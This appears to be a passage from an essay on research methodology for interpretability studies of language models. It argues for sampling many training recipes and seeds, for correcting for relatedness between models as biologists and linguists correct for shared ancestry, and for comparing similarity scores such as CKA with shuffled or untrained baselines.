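Interpretability researchers can add models to a study by training the same recipe (the combination of design, size, data and training method) again from a new seed, or by adding a different recipe. Adding seeds shows how much the mechanism varies within one recipe, but no number of seeds will show whether another recipe produces it.

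A formula makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose researchers measure some property of a mechanism, such as its relative depth, and want its average over a population of recipes. They draw *r* recipes at random and train *s* seeds of each. If the recipes differ from one another with variance *B*, and seeds of the same recipe differ with variance *W*, the variance of their estimate is

*B*/*r* + *W*/(*rs*).

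More seeds per recipe reduce only the second term. If *B* and *W* are both 1, then 4 recipes with 9 seeds each give a variance of 0.28, while 36 recipes with one seed each give 0.06, about a fifth of the variance for the same 36 models.

With only one seed per recipe, however, a researcher who gets different results from two recipes cannot tell whether the recipe or the seed made the difference. A sensible compromise is to train models on a few recipes with several seeds each, to measure how much the seed affects results, and on the remaining recipes with one or two seeds each.

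Trott's study of previous-token heads used four recipes, each for a different model size, with nine seeds per recipe. The nine seeds help support a claim about Pythia models of a given size. The study provides four cases for a claim about the effect of model size, but only one for a claim about models trained on other data, because all 36 models learned from the same data. A paper that reports "36 models" without this breakdown can easily give the wrong impression.

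Current studies tend to cover either seeds or recipes well. Bali and colleagues trained dozens of seeds of most recipes, but their models were all small. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, with no repeated runs. They asked whether language models, like human brains, use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. For each of 46 tasks, they identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. Interfering with one task's neurons reduced accuracy on tasks of the same kind about ten times as much as on tasks of other kinds.

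Han and colleagues found this pattern in all six models, with similar details across them, which is impressive for models of this size. But even if the six were independent random draws, up to 39 per cent of comparable models could lack the pattern. The claim that it appears in six capable models is therefore more accurate than the claim that it emerges in large language models.

### Released models are a convenience sample

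Six released models are not a random sample of any population. Developers release models they expect people to want, and rarely release failed or abandoned runs. They also copy one another's successful designs and train on much of the same web text. Researchers then usually choose well-known models that fit on their hardware. They cannot include many of the most capable models, because the developers keep the weights private.

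Examining only popular models can hide exceptions. If a mechanism forms only in designs that developers currently favour, it will appear in every popular model and look universal. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has relied too heavily on English speakers from Western industrialised countries.

Trott asks what would count as a representative sample of language models and finds no clear principles for choosing one. For a claim about models that people can download today, a researcher could list the models, group them by base model and sample from the groups. But most general claims are meant to cover models that don't exist yet, and the obvious population for those claims is all possible models.

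The set of possible models has no natural boundary. Linguists can limit possible languages to those that children can learn, but anyone can train a network on scrambled text, give it a design that nobody would use, or deliberately prevent a mechanism from forming. There is also no natural way to weight the possibilities, so "90 per cent of possible models" has no meaning until someone specifies how to sample them. For example, the low share of circles in Zhong and colleagues' clock-addition networks would have been different with a different spread of attention strengths.

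Researchers can define the universe of models themselves by listing the settings that may vary, the range for each, and how they will choose values within that range. For example, the universe might be transformers with 4 to 12 layers, trained on one of three named collections of text, with every combination equally likely. This is narrower than "language models", but it gives a percentage a definite meaning, and other researchers can check the percentage by drawing new models from the same universe.

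### Training a sample on purpose

Once researchers have defined such a universe, they can train models from it. Agricultural scientists have worked in a similar way for about a century, planning field trials by deciding which combinations of seed and fertiliser to use. Astronomers and linguists have less control, since they cannot create galaxies or raise communities of children on invented grammars.

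A planned comparison can give strong evidence about a cause with far fewer models than a survey needs. Suppose researchers suspect that a mechanism forms only if the training text contains computer code. They train 20 networks from different seeds, ten on text with code and ten on text without, and keep everything else the same. Suppose the mechanism forms in all ten networks trained with code and in none of the others. If code made no difference, the chance that ten successes among the 20 networks would all fall in the code group is 1 in 184,756. Fu and colleagues made this kind of planned comparison by removing information from the training text.

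Changing one factor at a time is easy to interpret, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, the restraint on weight growth that Bali and colleagues tested mattered especially in the deeper models, so someone who tried it only in a shallow model might have dismissed it. To catch these effects, researchers can train every combination of the factors they care about. The number of runs grows quickly, since five factors with two settings each make 32 recipes, or 96 runs with three seeds per recipe. Some statistical designs need only a well-chosen half or quarter of the combinations, but they can't separate some of the combined effects.

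Public suites already provide some of the needed models for free. The Pythia suite includes models of various sizes and seeds, and it provides checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points in training. Trott ran the whole study of previous-token heads on a 2022 Mac laptop.

Training such a suite takes much more computation. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so one run of the 410-million-parameter model on Pythia's 300 billion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²⁰ calculations. A data-centre chip that sustains 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 12 weeks for that run and more than three years for all 36 models. With 64 chips, the whole set would take under three weeks. A university group could plausibly afford that, but not often. Llama 3 70B had 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, so by the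 same estimate, training it once took as much computation as some 8,500 runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

Checkpoints are the same model at different stages of training, so they do not add to the number of cases, but they can separate explanations that a comparison of finished models cannot. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which could not do their reasoning tasks, separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They took this as evidence that the full pattern depends on being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other six models and was trained on different data. Comparing checkpoints of a single capable model from before and after it learned to solve the tasks would hold size, design and source of data constant.

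Researchers who use a suite of models trained from different seeds should check that the starting weights differ, given the mistake Tang and colleagues found in one Pythia set. A suite also covers only the factors its makers chose to vary.

A designed set of small models leaves out the largest models, which are arguably the ones that matter, so it is best used together with a sample of released models. Researchers can use the designed set to learn what makes a mechanism form, and then predict which released models should have it. Six large models chosen to test that prediction, including some that should lack the mechanism, would provide stronger evidence than six chosen for their popularity.

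### Verdict: adapt the linguists' samples and leave the two-animal convention

Interpretability researchers should state the universe, the frame and the sample separately, as linguists do, and spread the sample across groups instead of taking whichever models are most convenient. When they are looking for exceptions, they should choose varied models, including unfashionable designs. When they want to estimate how common a mechanism is, they should define the universe precisely enough for someone else to sample from it. In both cases they should report the number of recipes and the number of seeds separately, along with the upper bound on the exception rate.

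Researchers should not treat a second case as proof that a mechanism is general. Two runs are a reasonable minimum for describing a single training recipe. To claim that at least 90 per cent of the recipe's runs have the mechanism, researchers need to examine at least 29 runs and find it in all of them. They have little excuse for stopping earlier when the models are small.

The linguists' norm needs adapting because it assumes that the cases already exist, whereas researchers can sometimes train new models. When they can afford to, their main evidence should come from a set of models designed for the comparison, with released models as a check. Researchers cannot currently do this for the largest models, so the most they can honestly claim is usually a count, such as "in all six models we examined".

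## Correcting for relatedness between models

The upper bound on the exception rate assumes that the models in a sample are independent, but released models rarely are. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in 20 language models from four developers, each of which built its five models in much the same way. These 20 models are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones. Biologists and linguists have spent decades working out how much this kind of relatedness weakens evidence.

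### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently, since some might have copied their neighbours or inherited the customs from common ancestors. Researchers who compare cultures, languages or species now call this Galton's problem.

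*Universal typological dependencies should be detectable in the history of language families* (Levinson, Greenhill and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem of relatedness with two features that always occur together in a group of related languages. If one ancestral language acquired both features and passed them on, a single coincidence could explain the pattern. If three branches of the family each acquired both features separately, coincidence is much less likely. The languages spoken today could look the same in both cases.

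*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) shows that relatedness can badly mislead a statistical test. Its example has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, and two traits that change randomly and independently of each other along every branch of the family tree. Within each group the traits are unrelated, but the two groups diverged early, so their averages differ in both traits and a line through the two clusters slopes. An ordinary regression treats the species as 40 independent points and finds a significant relationship. Felsenstein calculated that the number of independent points is "more nearly 3 than 40".

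Choosing species at random doesn't correct for relatedness. If two species each split into 100 nearly identical ones, a random 50 of the 200 still contain little more information than the original two.

Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that adapt to present conditions so quickly that ancestry leaves no trace. Researchers can then treat species as independent, but they should say that they are assuming such rapid adaptation. The assumption would be a poor one for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning usually starts with all of the base model's weights and changes them only modestly.

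### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein solved this by analysing differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species started from the same ancestor, so any difference between them arose after they split. That difference is therefore independent of the difference between another pair of sister species.

In an invented example, species A and B split 2 million years ago, as did species C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs had split 49 million years earlier.

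| Species | Body size | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 8 |
| C | 32 | 32 |
| D | 28 | 28 |

Treating the four points as independent gives a correlation of 0.96 between body size and brain size, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The method of independent contrasts corrects for relatedness between the points.

1. Subtract B from A, which gives −4 for body size and +4 for brain size. Species that have been apart for longer should differ more, so divide by the square root of the total branch length between them, √(2 + 2) = 2. The first contrast is (−2, +2).
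2. Do the same for C and D. The second contrast is (+2, +2).
3. Replace each pair with an estimate of its ancestor. Here this is the plain average, (10, 10) for A and B and (30, 30) for C and D. If the branches had different lengths, the species on the shorter branch would get more weight.
4. Lengthen the branch below each ancestor, because the average is only an estimate. For branches of length *v*₁ and *v*₂ the addition is *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), which is 1 here, so 49 becomes 50.
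5. Subtract one ancestor from the other, which gives 20 for both traits, and divide by √(50 + 50) = 10. The third contrast is (+2, +2).

The order of subtraction is arbitrary, so the correlation has to be measured from zero rather than the average. It is (−4 + 4 + 4)/12 = 0.33, which is far from significant (*p* = 0.67). Almost all of the original correlation came from the one old split between the two pairs, which now counts only once.

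### Adding a map

Contrasts correct for descent but not for borrowing between neighbours. A regression can correct for both. To test whether languages with feature X tend to have feature Y, a linguist can fit

log-odds that language *i* has X = *a* + *b* × (1 if *i* has Y, otherwise 0) + *t*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ.

The term *t*ᵢ adjusts for the language's ancestry and *s*ᵢ for its location. Under the regression, close relatives tend to have similar values of *t*, and near neighbours similar values of *s*. The estimate of *b* shrinks towards zero if ancestry and geography are enough to explain why X and Y occur together, and stays large if the two features repeatedly occur together in distant, unrelated languages. This method can use every language, whereas picking one language per group discards most of the data.

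Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025), used a regression of this kind and added a term for large regions of the world. They started with an archive of more than 2,000 proposed universals and kept the 191 they could test with Grambank, all of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". Each test used 329 to 2,226 languages, and the average was 1,653. Nobody knows the true family tree of the world's languages, so they repeated each analysis on 100 plausible trees.

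| Analysis | Universals supported, out of 191 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 174 (91%) |
| Correction for descent and geography | 89 (47%) |
| The same correction, plus a test of whether the features changed together | 60 (31%) |

The last test compares two accounts of how a pair of features evolved along the tree. In the first, the features evolve independently. In the second, a language's chance of gaining or losing one feature depends on whether it has the other. Verkerk and colleagues counted a universal as supported only if the second account fitted much better across the 100 trees. They set a demanding threshold because they ran so many tests that some would otherwise have passed by luck.

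The choice of tree matters somewhat. When the researchers corrected only for language family, without a global tree, 67 of the 89 universals still had support. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a universal is false. But the drop from 174 to 89 is too large to ignore, and it suggests that an uncorrected survey of related AI models could be wrong about as often as it is right.

Greenberg's Universal 4, about verb-final languages and postpositions, was among the best supported. Sweeping claims, such as that languages using only suffixes have postpositions, did poorly. Verkerk and colleagues found no sign that universals from small or geographically skewed samples were less likely to hold up. A convenience sample can apparently be a good source of hypotheses, provided someone tests them properly later.

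### Universal or specific to a lineage?

In *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals* (2011), Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that word order depends mainly on the history of each lineage. They built separate trees for four language families (Austronesian, Indo-European, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan) and tested whether eight word-order features had changed together within each. No pair of features was strongly linked in all four families, and most links appeared in only one. The order of verb and object was linked to the use of prepositions or postpositions in both Austronesian and Indo-European, but the link seemed to have arisen through different patterns of change in the two families.

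Several linguists objected. Roger Levy and Hal Daumé pointed out that failing to detect a link is not evidence that the link is absent. The same four researchers, writing as Levinson and colleagues, replied that they had examined hundreds of changes and that any reasonably strong bias would have shown up. But they agreed that their test could not measure support for the claim that two features are independent.

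Word order has changed so little in the Bantu languages that four of the eight features did not vary. The test could therefore have found a link in Bantu for only 6 of the 28 pairs of features, so most pairs could not have shown a link in all four families. Michael Cysouw combined the results across the families and found that they did agree, though weakly.

The evidence for links within single families may also be weaker than it looked. In the conference abstract *Languages do not show lineage-specific trends in word-order universals*, linguists reran the Indo-European analysis with the original data and code. The method relies on a random search, which Dunn and colleagues had run six times for each pair of features. When the linguists used 100 longer runs, most of the links disappeared. Dunn and colleagues had taken a Bayes factor of 5 or more as strong evidence of a link. In the abstract's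 main example, the Bayes factor fell from 7.65 to about −2.

Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray worked on both the 2011 study and the 2025 one, which explicitly rejects the earlier conclusion that there are no enduring constraints. The later study is much stronger evidence because it covers far more languages and families. In it, however, Verkerk and colleagues suggest that some universals may be stronger in some families than in others.

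Levinson and colleagues also made a fair criticism of Dryer's practice of counting genera. Counting genera separately reduces Galton's problem but doesn't remove it, because two genera in the same family are still related. They thought all spoken languages probably descend from one or a few ancestors, in which case no sample of them is fully independent.

Linguists have not settled on one correction. Mauri and Sansò described in *Replicability all the way up* (2025) how Becker and Guzmán Naranjo applied different statistics to the data of earlier studies and sometimes reached different conclusions, particularly where the originals had overlooked descent or geography. Hammarström pointed out in *Replication, robustness or methodological competition?* (2025) that this tests whether results are robust to a change of method, which is narrower than what many people mean by replication. Shcherbakova,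 Gast and colleagues, whose study was one of those reanalysed, objected in *Different models, different assumptions, different findings* (2025) that the new analysis tested whether features are correlated, while theirs had tested whether the features evolved together. Dryer complained in *The value of replication* (2025) that readers often can't tell whether a study has controlled adequately for genealogy and geography.

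Interpretability researchers can expect the same disagreements. They should publish the corrected and uncorrected results together and state exactly what the correction assumes, so that others can try a different correction.

### A family tree for language models

Correcting for descent requires some idea of which models are related. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to infer this from the text that models produce. They took lines from collections of mathematics and computer code, cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters, and had every model continue it. The standard procedure used 128 such openings with 32 continuations each, and recorded only the first four characters of each continuation. For two models with probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂ of producing continuation *a* after opening *g*, the similarity is

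*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where the sums run over all openings and continuations. The distance between the models is −log *S*.

Suppose there were only one opening, "The sky was", and one model continued with "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "grey" 20 per cent. A second model that split 60 to 40 would have a similarity of 0.94 to the first and a distance of 0.06 from it. A third that split 10 to 90 would have a similarity of 0.35 to the first and a distance of about 1.1. A standard algorithm then turns the table of distances into a tree.

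Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They checked it on five models from the Mistral family whose history the developers had disclosed. The method recovered the true tree with the mathematics openings, but misplaced the root with the code openings, though it still recovered the branches. In the full set, most models clustered with others of their family.

OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were exceptions, ending up close together although they came from different organisations. Yax and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, since each learned from some version of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The method therefore measures how similar models' outputs are, whether the cause is shared weights or shared data. That is acceptable for spotting models that may not be independent, but the result is a family tree only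 in a loose sense.

Models with different names and developers can also fail in the same way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together, since texts with similar patterns compress into a smaller file. They then removed the similarity that would remain if the characters in the answers were scrambled, so that length and letter frequencies didn't count.

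On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models with more similar writing patterns were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. The correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), with capability and similarity of meaning held fixed. The effect was modest but had the same sign on every benchmark. This doesn't show that the models have a common origin, because two models could write alike for other reasons that the measure can't distinguish. Tieman and Markou suspect that developers have converged on similar data, designs and training methods, and perhaps trained on one another's models. If so, even models from separate developers are not fully independent cases.

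Tieman and Markou's study also had a version of Galton's problem. The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so one unusual model can affect 37 data points. They therefore calculated the uncertainty for each benchmark by resampling models rather than pairs. Interpretability papers that compare every model with every other should do the same.

### What 20 related models are worth

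A rough correction needs only the size of the families and a guess at how alike their members are. If *n* models come in equal families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

As ρ, the correlation between models in the same family, rises from 0 to 1, the effective sample size falls from the number of models to the number of families. For 20 models in 4 families of 5 with ρ = 0.8, it is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 4.8. If all 20 have the mechanism, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the exception rate is roughly 47 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for 20 independent models.

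| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Upper bound on exceptions after 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 47% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

These bounds are approximate because the formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average but not for the chance of seeing no exceptions, which also depends on how the exceptions cluster. For example, suppose that with probability 0.8 all five members of a family copy one result, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation is again 0.8, but the bound is about 42 per cent. The formula also treats the four families as independent, which makes the bounds too optimistic.

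A bigger difficulty is that researchers can't estimate ρ from the data when every model has the mechanism, because they need to see whether the models that lack it cluster in families. They can instead use a value estimated from a similar mechanism that only some models have, or report the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table. The most cautious choice is to count each family once.

Adding more models from families already in the sample barely increases the effective sample size. With four families and ρ = 0.8, it cannot exceed 4/0.8 = 5, even with a thousand fine-tuned versions of each base model. Adding one model from a fifth family would raise it from 4.8 to about 5.8.

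### Where the tree breaks down

A family tree assumes that lineages split and then stay apart. Language models violate this in several ways.

A model made by averaging other models' weights has two or more parents. Training on another model's output can connect lineages that share no weights, as Tang and colleagues found, and shared training data connects almost all models. A tree can't represent these connections between branches, so independent contrasts, which assume a tree, can't correct for them.

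The regression copes better because it doesn't require a tree. It needs a table of how similar each pair of cases should be if there were no real link between the features, and it can use several such tables. Verkerk and colleagues used one for ancestry and another for geography. For AI models, one table could record shared weights and another the overlap in training data, which would be roughly equivalent to geography for languages. But fitting several tables takes many cases, and a study of 20 or 30 models can't reliably separate their effects.

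Undisclosed training recipes are a harder problem, because outsiders can't fill in the table if a developer doesn't say what a model learned from. Inferring the relationships from the models' outputs is a partial substitute, but it is less reliable for closed models. Yax and colleagues note that a chat interface adds hidden text to the user's prompt, so two models given the same prompt may not be continuing the same text.

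Inferred trees can also make the argument circular. Levinson and colleagues wanted to test claims about word order, so they built their language trees from vocabulary. A tree based on word order would have assumed part of the answer. An interpretability researcher would face the same problem if they grouped models by how they continue lines of code, then asked whether a mechanism for completing code is general. Models that developed the mechanism independently may look related because they share it, and the correction would then discount good evidence. The researcher should use the models' documented history where it exists, and otherwise infer relationships from a task that has little to do with the mechanism.

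Ancestral models that are still available create a further complication, because tree-building algorithms place every case at the tip of a branch. This is rarely a problem in biology, where the common ancestor of two living species is normally extinct. But Mistral 7B, for example, is placed beside its own descendants.

Surviving ancestors make it easier to test whether two features are linked. Biologists and linguists have to guess what most ancestors were like, whereas an interpretability researcher can examine the base model. Suppose fine-tuning weakened the previous-token heads in models from three separate lineages, and the induction heads stopped working each time. Those three paired changes would be better evidence of a link than a hundred related models that have both kinds of head.

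### Recounting a study of 23 models

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context changes a model's internal representation of a word. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and into others that emphasised, for example, what the thing it names looks or feels like, and measured how the word's representation moved. Their 23 models come from six families: six each from Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four each from Llama and Mistral, two from Gemma 2 and one from DeepSeek.

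No single direction dominated these movements in any of the 23 models, and the strongest accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation. If the models were independent, the absence of exceptions would limit the exception rate among comparable models to about 12 per cent. Counting each family once gives six cases and a bound of 39 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8 within families, the effective sample size is about 6.9 and the bound about 35 per cent. Hu and colleagues' finding still looks fairly general, since it holds in every family they tried, but counting all 23 models as independent makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

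Another of their results is more vulnerable to relatedness. They compared the pattern of movements in each model with the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, their most capable model, and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, matched it more closely. The correlation was 0.779 (*p* < 0.001). This analysis covered 16 models, leaving out Pythia, and five of the 16 were siblings of Qwen2.5-32B. Siblings may match it for reasons unrelated to capability, such as sharing much of their training data.

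If the averages of the five families showed the same correlation of 0.779, the *p*-value would be about 0.12 and the correlation would no longer be significant by the usual standard. The result could still be right. The trend could also hold within families, which would be useful evidence of a different kind. Hu and colleagues could check the result by using the best model from each family as the reference in turn and leaving out the other models in that family.

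### Verdict: adopt the principle, simplify the method

Interpretability researchers should give related models less weight than independent ones. When they make a claim about models in general, they should report the number of lineages as well as the number of models, and give the bound on exceptions under more than one assumed correlation between related models. Fine-tuned versions of one base model should count as a single case when the claim is about models trained separately. If a result depends on counting related models as independent, researchers should say so in the abstract.

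Researchers should leave the full regression aside for now unless they have hundreds of models with known histories. A complicated correction based on a doubtful tree would give a false impression of precision. Repeating the analysis with one model per lineage is cruder, but readers can understand and check it. Trees inferred from outputs are useful mainly as a warning that two supposedly separate models may be related.

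For researchers who can train their own models, starting each one from different random weights, with no distillation between them, is better than any of these corrections because the models then have no inherited mechanisms. The models will still share a design and training data unless the researchers vary those too.

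## Comparing measured similarity with a baseline

Even models with no common ancestry can look alike for uninteresting reasons. A similarity score should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is the score to expect if the claimed similarity were absent. Suppose two separately trained models score 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of how similar their internal representations are. On one popular measure, two models with nothing in common can also score about 0.8, so the number means little without the baseline.

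### Two ways to score similarity

Neurons in different models rarely correspond one to one, so researchers compare how the models arrange the same inputs. Suppose two tiny models each store one number per word.

| | cat | dog | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

To compute *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), researchers first shift each model's numbers so that they average zero, as these already do. They then multiply the numbers for every pair of words, which gives each model a table of similarities. Cat and dog get 2 in both tables, while cat and van get −4 in A's table and −1 in B's. (Real models store many numbers per word, so the entry is a sum of products.) If the tables are *K* and *L*, then

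CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

which is 64/100 = 0.64 here. Rotating a model's space or changing its scale makes no difference, so a model that stored 20, 10, −10 and −20 would score 1 with model A.

The *shared nearest neighbours* score depends only on which inputs are close together. For each input, researchers find the *k* closest inputs in each model and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. With *k* = 1, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and so are car and van. The score is therefore 1, even though the distances between the words in models A and B match only partly.

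### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known general claim based on such scores. It proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name compares pictures and text to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there can see.

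Huh and colleagues expect representations to converge partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They also argue that larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models by giving Wikipedia pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, then counting shared neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image models, but the highest score was only 0.16. They left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item, two unrelated models would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above chance, but the models still share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

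### Why unrelated models can score high

CKA can have a much higher chance level. If two models give each of *n* inputs *d* independent random numbers, their CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 numbers per input and 0.80 for 4,096. Random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, which makes each input similar only to itself. This is true in both models, so their similarity tables match.

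*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that activations in real models are correlated, which lowers their effective number of dimensions and so reduces the bias. But the bias can still be large. Murphy (2024) used brain recordings, which typically have few stimuli and many measurements, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the stimuli did not drastically change the ordinary CKA score.

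Depth adds a second problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if the models weren't converging.

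### Shuffling the items

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured the chance level directly. They kept one model's items in order and shuffled the other's, so that a picture of a lighthouse might go with a caption about a frog. This breaks the link between the models and leaves everything else about them unchanged. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time and rescaled the real score *s*:

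calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

For example, a narrow pair of models with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets an adjusted score of 0.20. A wide pair with a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.68 gets only 0.06, although its raw score was higher.

To correct for picking the best layers, Gröger and colleagues applied each shuffle to all the layers of the second model and recorded the score of the best layer pair. They then compared the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Correcting each layer pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated results.

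They applied this method to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local relationships, meaning which items are near which, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The evidence for local convergence is good, but the remaining correlation of 0.45 for CKA is too large to rule out global convergence.

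### What exactly converges

Unlike shared neighbours, CKA covers all the items at once and depends on distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. For each model, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees shared.

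This score also rose with capability after calibration, which suggested that convergence is not just local. When the researchers also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the tree score and the neighbour score fell to 35 and 39 per cent of their original values at a moderate setting, and to less than 6 per cent at a stricter one. The extra requirement can only lower a score, so the fall is less informative than the fact that the rise with capability also flattened. Models seem to converge much more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

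The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looked. The tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1.

Shi and colleagues also criticised the calibration by Gröger and colleagues because its threshold for the best layer pair comes from whichever layers score highest by chance, which may not be the layers that really match. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not reverse the trend. Whether models converge globally therefore remains an open question.

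Even the local result depends on the number of items compared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidate neighbours to 0.008 with 15 million. With more candidates, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when *k* grew in proportion to the number of items, so the two models agree on broad categories. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to comparing the models over shorter distances. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the finer comparison alone can't explain a fall to 0.008.

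A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. It would be a clear success against the shuffled baseline, although the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Beating chance shows that two models have something in common, which is much weaker evidence than showing that they represent things the same way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. That seems right, because these results depend so much on those choices.

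### Untrained networks that look alike

Shuffling also can't rule out that a shared design caused the similarity. Across 14 models and 800 reasoning problems, Usama and Chang reported average CKA scores of 0.612 for trained language models and 0.864 for untrained ones. Untrained models also scored higher on shared neighbours, with 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained models. With five neighbours per problem, the chance level on this measure is about 0.006, so the untrained models scored almost 100 times chance.

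A raw CKA of 0.612 is therefore no evidence that training led these models to a common representation. Usama and Chang also conclude that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes only from shared design and data. Their averages don't establish this, because training may have removed one kind of similarity and created another. Subtracting 0.864 from 0.612 gives a negative number, which makes no sense as an amount of learned similarity.

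The trained models' average seems to obscure a large difference between layers. In the layers before a simple classifier can predict whether the model will answer correctly, the trained models scored 0.875, about the same as untrained models overall. In the later layers, they scored 0.274. Untrained models' scores might also vary by layer, so a fair comparison would need their scores for the same layers.

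CKA may also be a poor measure for untrained networks, because random weights largely preserve the similarities already present in the inputs. Attention in an untrained transformer spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token, where Usama and Chang measured, receives roughly an average of all the words in the problem. Two such models will probably both represent arithmetic problems as similar to one another, simply because many of them contain "how many". The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different subjects and formats, which made such shared patterns of similarity more likely.

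Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, corrected for this by removing from each model's similarity table the part that the similarity of the raw inputs predicts. They illustrated the method with the first layers of image networks:

| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights | 0.99 | 0.43 |
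| A trained network and its fine-tuned copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The illustration used only 20 images, and noisy copies of a trained network aren't quite the same as untrained networks. In a larger test, the correction helped distinguish trained pairs from random ones in the first half of the network, but hardly at all in the second half. Usama and Chang report no such correction, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.864 comes from the design and how much from the problems.

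Untrained networks sometimes score lower than trained ones. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) compared a fully trained network for satellite radar images with copies trained on less data or none. On three of its four test sets, an untrained copy had a CKA of 0.64 to 0.70 with the fully trained network, and the score rose to between 0.83 and 0.88 as the training data increased. Because the untrained copy already scored at least 0.64 on those sets, only the rise can count as evidence of learning.

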